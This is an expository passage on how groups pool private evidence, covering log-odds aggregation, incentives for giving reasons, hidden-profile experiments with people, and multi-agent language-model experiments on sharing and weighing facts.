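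Let ρ be the share of evidence that any two experts have in common. After t forecasts without explanations, the group gets the best estimate by dividing the sum of the experts' log likelihood ratios by 1 + (t − 1)ρ and adding the result to the prior log odds, much as in the earlier model of partly shared evidence. This corrects for overlap on average, but the group can't tell which part of a particular forecast repeats evidence it has already counted. When the experts explain their forecasts, the group adds only the part of each expert's evidence that no earlier expert had.

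Suppose there are ten experts and ρ is 1/2. On average, their forecasts alone move the log odds as far as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts would. If all ten share the same half of their evidence, explanations reveal one common half and ten private halves, which are equivalent to 5.5 independent experts. If the overlaps are arranged so that new information runs out as quickly as the model allows, explanations bring the total to only 2.0 independent experts. Explanations add nothing if the experts' evidence is entirely separate or identical, because the forecasts alone are then enough.

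These figures assume that explanations reveal every piece of evidence perfectly, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments to future work. Still, the model implies that reasons are worth asking for when people share some but not all of their sources.

Writing a good explanation takes effort, and a payment for accuracy alone doesn't reward it. Srinivasan and colleagues consider a supervisor who states a probability after reading each expert's report, with each expert paid according to how much their report improved the supervisor's log score. A supervisor who trusts an expert will adopt the expert's probability with or without an explanation, so the expert can skip the explanation and earn the same. Later experts then can't tell what is new, which hurts the group.

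In their solution, the supervisor commits to ignoring any forecast that comes without reasons, so an expert who gives only a number earns nothing. If the payment is large enough to cover the effort, giving an honest probability with honest reasons is an equilibrium. In the factory, one inspector's test lowers the expected log loss by 0.067. If writing up a test costs £10 of effort, the payment must be more than about £149 per unit of log score. The third inspector's test lowers it by only 0.050, which raises the minimum to about £200.

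The scheme has two weak points. The supervisor has to ignore forecasts given without reasons, even when they are plainly informative, and experts may doubt that the supervisor will do so. An expert could also report an honest probability, support it with false reasons, and receive the same payment. To discourage this, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying experts for the accuracy of the supervisor's later forecasts, which falls if false reasons mislead later experts.

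### Reasons to mislead

These payments suit experts who don't care what the group decides. Committee members usually do care, and Dietrich and Spiekermann cite Coughlan (2000), Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) and Gerardi and Yariv (2007) as showing that people may have reasons to manipulate a discussion even when they all want the correct decision. For example, if the manager scraps a part only when all three inspectors report a flag, an inspector with a clean result should claim a flag, for the same reason that honest voting was a mistake under the unanimity rule.

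This reason to lie disappears if the inspectors can compare results and then vote as they think best. After an honest discussion, even the inspectors with thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 all vote the same way, so unanimity rule gives the same decisions as majority rule.

Larger differences in goals can end honest discussion. If the other inspectors believe every claim, the inspector with a threshold of 0.2 can get more parts scrapped by always claiming that the test flagged the part. If the others realize this, they will ignore the claims and rely on their own two tests. The error rate then rises from 18.9 to 23.9 per cent, because the group has lost one inspector's evidence.

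Suspicion can also lead a group to ignore honest members. Suppose the others don't know whether this inspector has a threshold of 0.2 and always claims a flag, or has a threshold of 0.5 and tells the truth. If only one of the others has a flag and this inspector claims one too, they should scrap the part as long as the chance that the inspector is the exaggerator is below about 70 per cent. Above that, they should ignore the claim, even though it may be true.

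Evidence that others can check solves much of this problem. If inspectors have to show the test record, they can't invent a flag. Hiding a clean result doesn't help either, because colleagues who know that the inspector ran a test will infer from the missing record that the result was clean. This inference is weaker if tests sometimes fail to produce a result, since the inspector may then have nothing to show.

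### Designing a discussion

In most of these models, wide participation matters more than equal speaking time. A member with more evidence can reasonably talk for longer, but a group that hears only one or two people may do worse than if it had voted immediately. According to Chingoma and Haret's results, undecided members should speak too, especially in support of the option that is behind. If there isn't time to hear from nearly everyone, a group whose members have separate evidence may do better to combine their initial probabilities without discussion.

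Members should start with evidence that they think nobody else has. Otherwise the discussion will tend to favour what many people already know. If each person who knows an item has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning it, an item that six people know has a 47 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 10 per cent for an item that only one person knows. The chair can correct for this by asking each member for something new before anyone discusses familiar evidence, and by alternating between evidence for and against. If members also give the source of each item, listeners can tell when two people are describing the same one.

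*The interdependence of social deliberation and judgment aggregation* argues that the best way to organize a discussion and the best rule for combining the group's judgments afterwards depend on each other. For example, the product rule is exact for the nine members' initial probabilities, but not for their probabilities after one member has explained an item to everybody.

Members should write down their probabilities and a brief summary of their evidence before anybody speaks. The initial probabilities show who disagrees, and so who probably has something to add. They also let the group recover from a bad discussion. If hearing one member's item of evidence has lowered the accuracy of the nine members' vote to 79.7 per cent, they can go back to the initial probabilities and still be right 93.3 per cent of the time. Without that record, they may be unable to work out what the silent members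 knew.

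## What experiments show about groups that share evidence

Experimenters can test a discussion by deciding who receives which facts, then checking whether the group reaches the conclusion that all the facts together support. Groups that talk freely usually move only part of the way toward that conclusion, and sometimes they get no closer. But many of these experiments don't compare discussion with a good pooling rule, so they can't show whether talking was worth the effort.

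### Hidden profiles

In a hidden profile, the best option looks inferior to most or all members until they combine the facts that each of them holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave 57 groups of four students descriptions of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In 18 groups, every member read everything. In the other 39, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. In some of these groups, the facts each member received favoured B, and in others they favoured B for half the members and C for the other half.

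| What members read | Members who preferred A before talking | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% |
| Part, favouring B | 25% | 24% |
| Part, favouring B or C | 21% | 12% |

When the facts were divided among the members, 18 per cent of the groups that reached a decision chose A. Following the initial preference of one randomly picked member would have led to A slightly more often, 23 per cent of the time. Across all conditions, 52 of 56 groups chose a candidate who had the most initial supporters or tied for the most, so the discussions worked much like a vote. The students knew that others in their group might have different information, and splitting their initial support between B and C did not help them discover that A was the best candidate.

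A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod supports this result. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarizes the meta-analysis as finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had all of them.

Some groups do better than Stasser and Titus's students. For *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) recruited 96 people in 24 groups of four. The groups had 15 minutes to chat about problems such as where to evacuate a village. Discussion raised the share of correct answers from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent. People who had all the facts from the start were right 60.4 per cent of the time, so discussion closed a little over half of the gap.

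The experimenters chose facts so that the shared ones would mislead, so these failure rates don't show how often ordinary committees go wrong. When the shared facts favor the right choice, a group that ignores its members' private evidence can still choose correctly.

### Why shared facts dominate

Part of the explanation, as noted earlier, is that a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each member mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that all four members know comes up 76 per cent of the time. In the groups that were led towards B, A's good points and B's bad points were private, and A's bad points and B's good points were shared. The average discussion would then contain the following:

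| Candidate | Good points mentioned | Bad points mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 of 8 | 3.0 of 4 |
| B | 3.0 of 4 | 1.2 of 4 |

B appears clearly better, even though nobody has hidden anything or argued unfairly. The average discussion would favour A only if members had at least about a two-thirds chance of mentioning each fact they know.

Stasser and Titus add a second bias to this account. People more easily remember facts that support their current preference, and they expect each member of a group to argue for the option that member prefers. Recall tests before and after the discussion fit this explanation. In the groups with divided facts, members remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, but they had all read most of those points beforehand. They did not remember significantly more of its bad points, which other members could have told them.

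The imbalance is worse in larger groups. With eight members, the shared fact comes up 94 per cent of the time and the private one still only 30 per cent. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony*, studies have typically found that larger groups talk for longer and spend more of that time on shared information, but don't necessarily mention more private facts or make better decisions.

Repetition gives shared facts a further advantage. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that some failures occur because people don't correct for how often they have heard an argument. Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek found in 2003 that people were more likely to switch to the better option when nobody repeated the shared information.

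### What helped and what failed

Mentioning private facts seems to matter more than the general balance of the conversation. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. All three members received half the facts, and the rest were divided equally among them. The groups talked more about the shared facts, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

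Getting more facts into the discussion does not always improve a group's choice. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model facilitated discussions in human groups. The groups shared more facts, and a wider range of them, without talking for longer, but they were no more likely to choose the best option. Members had already found a different option the most attractive and may have interpreted the new facts in its favour.

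Organized disagreement has a better record. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured option, made better decisions than groups that talked freely. But they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out, and the benefit may shrink when the shared facts are more misleading. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that an advocacy procedure made groups discuss more information, both shared and unshared.

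These results fit a distinction between discussing information and processing it that Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) draw in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, a review of 25 years of work. A group has to discuss enough information without bias, and then process enough of it without bias. A facilitator who only draws out more facts improves the discussion but not how the group processes what it hears.

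### A pooling rule that can find a hidden profile

In a hidden profile, every member prefers the wrong option, so a majority vote fails, as does any average of their judgments. The product rule can still find the right option without discussion if it starts from the right prior.

Take an example from Stasser and Titus in which three members choose between A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing. Everyone knows one of the facts for A and all four for B, and each member also knows two of the remaining facts for A. Each therefore sees three facts for A and four for B. Suppose the options start out equally likely, the facts are conditionally independent, and each fact doubles the odds of the option it favours. The probabilities that A is better are then:

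| Basis | Odds for A | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts alone | 1/8 | 0.11 |
| What each member knows | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| All 11 facts | 8 | 0.89 |

Each member reports a probability of 0.33 for A and so prefers B, even though each member's private evidence raised that probability from 0.11. All three reports already reflect the shared facts, so those facts belong in the prior. Multiplying the three reported odds and dividing twice by the prior odds of 1/8 gives (1/2)³ × 8² = 8, which is the correct odds for A and equals a probability of 0.89. Treating the prior probability as 1/2 would count the shared facts three times and give A a probability of only 0.11.

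To use this rule, members must also state the probability they would give based on the shared facts alone, as Dietrich proposes. They can do this only if they know which facts are shared, and Stasser and Titus's students did not. An experimenter does, and could calculate the rule's answer for every group from probabilities that members state before talking. None of the hidden-profile experiments described here compared the rule's answer with the group's.

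The rule would not solve every hidden profile. In one of the evacuation problems, one person knows that the river is just below the bridge and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge, but neither is alarming alone. When evidence is complementary in this way, the members' probabilities may not reveal it.

### When talking improved decisions

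Discussion has done much better when members can easily describe what they saw. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups of nine vote on which of two jars was in use, after each member had privately seen one ball from it. They compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without members being able to chat first. Without chat, the voting rules led to clearly different results, much as the theory of strategic voting predicts. Chat made the results more alike and improved decisions under all three rules. Members mostly told the truth about their draws, even in groups whose members wanted different outcomes.

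That experiment compared voting after discussion with voting without it. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) compared discussion with a stronger alternative, in which each vote is weighted by the voter's confidence. Three people each watched a different rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue disks, and had to decide whether all three sequences came from a fair coin or from one that gives red 60 per cent of the time. Each gave an answer and the probability that it was right. They then talked, usually for less than two minutes, and gave a joint answer.

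The researchers also combined the private answers by adding log odds. Because the two coins were equally likely and the sequences independent, this is the product rule with a prior of 1/2. If one person is 76 per cent sure of the biased coin and the other two are each 51 per cent sure of the fair one, the rule gives the biased coin 75 per cent, even though a majority vote would choose the fair coin.

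The real groups were about as accurate as the rule and more accurate than a majority vote. They weighted members somewhat more equally than the rule did and were less confident in their conclusions. So people can combine independent evidence well by talking, but here a formula did about as well without a conversation. The sample was small, with seven groups making 12 decisions each. The comparison also put majority voting at a disadvantage, because in two of the four kinds of problem the evidence supported one member against the other two.

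In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked an audience of 5,180 people factual questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the individual answers, and the average of just four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. Because the groups debated separately, a mistake in one debate could not spread to the others.

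This comparison is with a plain average, and nobody had been given private evidence. The gain could come from sharing knowledge, noticing implausible guesses, or giving better-informed people more say. A rule that identified the better-informed people might have captured some of that gain.

Forecasting teams provide evidence about longer conversations. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to teams that could share information and reasons. Working in a team improved both calibration and the ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't. This doesn't settle whether teams beat an extremized average of people who worked alone. That is the fair comparison, because the tournament tests of extremizing showed that it improves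 a team's average less when members have already shared their information.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Exchanging numbers without reasons has had more mixed results. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students answered factual questions about geography and crime, each five times. Between rounds, some saw the average answer of their group of 12, some saw every member's answer, and some saw neither. Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together and became more confident, but the group average did not become more accurate.

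In a published reply, Farrell (2011) pointed out that social influence had helped the individuals. This follows from the earlier identity that the squared error of an average equals the members' average squared error minus their squared disagreement. If disagreement falls while the error of the average stays the same, the members' average squared error must fall by as much as the squared disagreement. The exchange should therefore help someone who will consult only one member, but not someone who can average them all.

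In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that the average itself became more accurate when people exchanged estimates in a network where everyone had the same number of contacts. More accurate people tended to revise their answers less, so the average moved towards theirs. When one central person was connected to everyone, that person's errors could pull the group away from the truth. The process is the repeated averaging described earlier, except that the weight people give their own opinion carries some information about how accurate it is.

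None of these experiments gave people separate evidence. They show how groups treat guesses based on general knowledge, but not how exchanging numerical estimates would affect people who had each observed something different.

### Language models with different evidence

Researchers can use language models to repeat a discussion many times and change one feature at a time. Li, Naito and Shirado built HiddenBench, a collection of 65 hidden profiles. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single models with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1 per cent.

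The researchers then looked for the point of failure in 18 of the problems:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent must state all its facts first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The models could use the facts once they had them but didn't share them without being told to. In the third procedure, each agent shared one or two relevant facts per round and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Nobody told the agents that their information differed. Adding one agent instructed to dissent was less reliable. On three problems, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 per cent and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 per cent.

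Most HiddenBench problems were chosen because GPT-4.1 usually failed them when given only some of the facts and solved them when given all of them. A vote before discussion was therefore bound to do badly. The experiment also didn't include a rule for combining probabilities.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, turned the usual problem around by dividing evidence on purpose. Their system, InfoDelphi, forecasts yes/no questions from prediction markets using up to 20 documents per question. Three agents all receive the most relevant half of the documents, and the system divides the rest among them. After making a forecast, each agent sends the others its reasons and the documents it cites, but not its probability. The agents then forecast again, and the system averages the results. The squared losses on 250 questions were:

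| Arrangement | Squared loss |
|---|---|
| All agents read everything and exchange reasons and probabilities | 0.1815 |
| Always forecast the share of questions that resolved "yes" | 0.1782 |
| Divided documents, no discussion | 0.1698 |
| Divided documents, exchange of probabilities only | 0.1687 |
| All agents read everything and exchange reasons only | 0.1649 |
| Divided documents, exchange of reasons | 0.1647 |

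Discussion lowered the loss from 0.1698 to 0.1647, which was not a statistically significant difference. There was a large difference between dividing the documents and the usual debate, in which agents with identical evidence quickly converged, but hiding the probabilities almost eliminated it on these questions. On a second set of 231 questions, dividing the documents gave a loss of 0.2212, clearly better than the 0.2426 from reading everything and exchanging reasons.

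Adjusting the average forecast reduced the loss more than discussion did. The agents were overconfident, so Li, Tao and colleagues moved the average towards 0.30, adjusting forecasts above that point more strongly than those below it. This lowered the loss from 0.1698 to 0.1596 when applied to the first forecasts, before any discussion. Discussion and adjustment together lowered it to 0.1575. The researchers chose the adjustment using the same 250 questions, which favours it slightly, but the unchanged settings also lowered the loss after discussion on the second set, from 0.2212 to 0.2006.

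*Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests the product rule itself against majority voting and debate. Five models answered multiple-choice questions from six collections. The researchers estimated each model's probabilities from five responses, calibrated them, and multiplied them, assuming a uniform prior. This beat majority voting by 2.7 to 11.8 percentage points. It also beat the best of 12 forms of debate on every collection, but only by 0.3 to 2.2 points, and some of those margins are within the variation between runs.

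Two features of the experiment favour the product. The debates did not use the trained calibration step, and without that step multiplying brought only marginal gains. All the models also read the same question, so they differed only in their training and had no private facts to share. Zhang and colleagues also use a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell to show that no vote or debate can be more informative than all the private evidence together. The same limit applies to a product of probabilities, so the theorem doesn't show which method comes closer to it.

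### Evidence that gets lost or counted twice after the discussion

A group may state its evidence and still pass the wrong selection of it to whoever decides. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, separated this problem from the failure to state evidence at all. They wrote 60 problems, each with five facts that support the best of three options, three true facts that favour a competitor, and four irrelevant facts. For each problem, they varied which kinds of fact all four agents knew and which only one agent knew, without changing the wording. A script then had the agents state every fact, and a model decided from notes that contained only some of those facts.

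Keeping the facts that the fewest agents had mentioned, which is meant to protect private evidence, was no better than keeping facts at random when averaged over all arrangements. It led to the right choice in 90 to 97 per cent of cases when the supporting facts were private and the misleading ones shared, as in a classic hidden profile, but in only 18 to 40 per cent when the roles were reversed. Selecting relevant facts failed in different cases, because the misleading facts were relevant too. Success depended on whether the notes preserved the balance of evidence between the options. Asking members for something new is therefore a good way to get evidence into a discussion, but novelty is a poor basis for deciding what to leave out of the minutes.

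The notes also named the agents who had stated each fact, and the deciding model gave extra weight to facts with many names beside them. In the classic arrangement, with every fact in the notes, removing the names raised accuracy by 14 percentage points for a Qwen model, 13 for a Llama model and 24 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which went from 72.8 to 97.2 per cent. The extra names were not evidence for a fact, because the experimenters had given the same fact to everyone. Four names would have been a good reason for more confidence if four people had each observed the fact independently.

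### Which comparisons test the value of talking

A discussion can beat a single member or a majority vote and still be worse than a good pooling rule. The experiments differ in how hard a test they set:

| Experiment | Separate evidence? | Alternatives to discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Stasser and Titus | Yes | Groups with all the facts |
| Goeree and Yariv | Yes | Voting without talk |
| Meyen and colleagues | Yes | Majority vote and product rule |
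| Navajas and colleagues | Not assigned | Plain average |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Not assigned | Answers without social influence |
| HiddenBench | Yes | Answers before discussion, and one model with all the facts |
| InfoDelphi | Partly | Single models, and plain and adjusted averages |
| Zhang and colleagues | No, only different training | Majority vote, weighted log odds and product rule |

Only Meyen and colleagues compared discussion between people who held separate evidence with the rule that is exact for that evidence, and the two performed about equally well. Chu and Shen similarly compared the product rule with forwarding the facts in the language-model tests described earlier. Forwarding the facts did better only where theory predicts a reporting loss.

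Comparing a group with a single fully informed model can mislead in either direction. On HiddenBench, that model's performance shows how much the group is missing. In the InfoDelphi experiment, single models that read every document had losses of at least 0.1937, worse than three agents that each read part of the evidence and did not communicate. A model can have all the evidence and still use it badly, so a group that beats it may still be far from the pooled-evidence probability.

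### Unmentioned, ignored or counted twice

A group can make a wrong decision after a discussion because its members didn't mention some evidence, ignored evidence they heard, or counted the same evidence more than once. Most experiments with people record only the facts mentioned and the final choice, so they can't fully separate these causes.

Evidence that never came up is the easiest to detect. Imel and colleagues let agents discuss HiddenBench problems freely and gave the full transcript to a model that had taken no part:

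| What the deciding model received | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 22.1% | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| No notes | 33.8% | 36.9% | 35.9% |
| All the facts | 70.3% | 61.5% | 89.7% |

The transcripts were worse than nothing because they contained the misleading shared facts and almost none of the private ones. A text search found that agents had stated at most 2.4 per cent of their private facts in full, though it may have missed paraphrases. Asking agents to give evidence before recommending an option raised the Llama model's accuracy when using the transcripts by 31 points, but made no detectable difference to the Qwen model's.

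In HiddenBench, forcing agents to state every fact improved results, which shows that their failure to share facts was the main obstacle. But it also meant that they heard all the facts before anyone could argue for an option, so some of the improvement may have come from preventing an early consensus.

It is harder to show that people ignored a fact. The language-model facilitator led human groups to share more but didn't improve their choices, which suggests that members didn't use what they heard. They may instead have heard too little to change the balance. In the example with 11 facts, suppose one member reveals one private fact for A. The other two now know four facts on each side, while the speaker still knows three for A and four for B. Nobody yet has a reason to prefer A, even though everyone has weighed the evidence correctly. Giving the same transcript to someone with no earlier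 preference would help distinguish the two explanations. If the newcomer chooses A and the members don't, the members' attachment to their first opinions probably explains the difference.

A test for double counting must change only the apparent number of sources, as Imel and colleagues did with the names. They also reassigned the names at random while keeping the facts in the same order, and accuracy rose by about 13 points for both the Qwen and Llama models, so the order of the facts did not cause the increase. In a live conversation, a repeated fact is easier to remember, and several people may repeat it because they checked it separately. An experimenter who only counts repetitions can't tell whether listeners counted the fact twice, remembered it better, or correctly inferred that it had more than one source.
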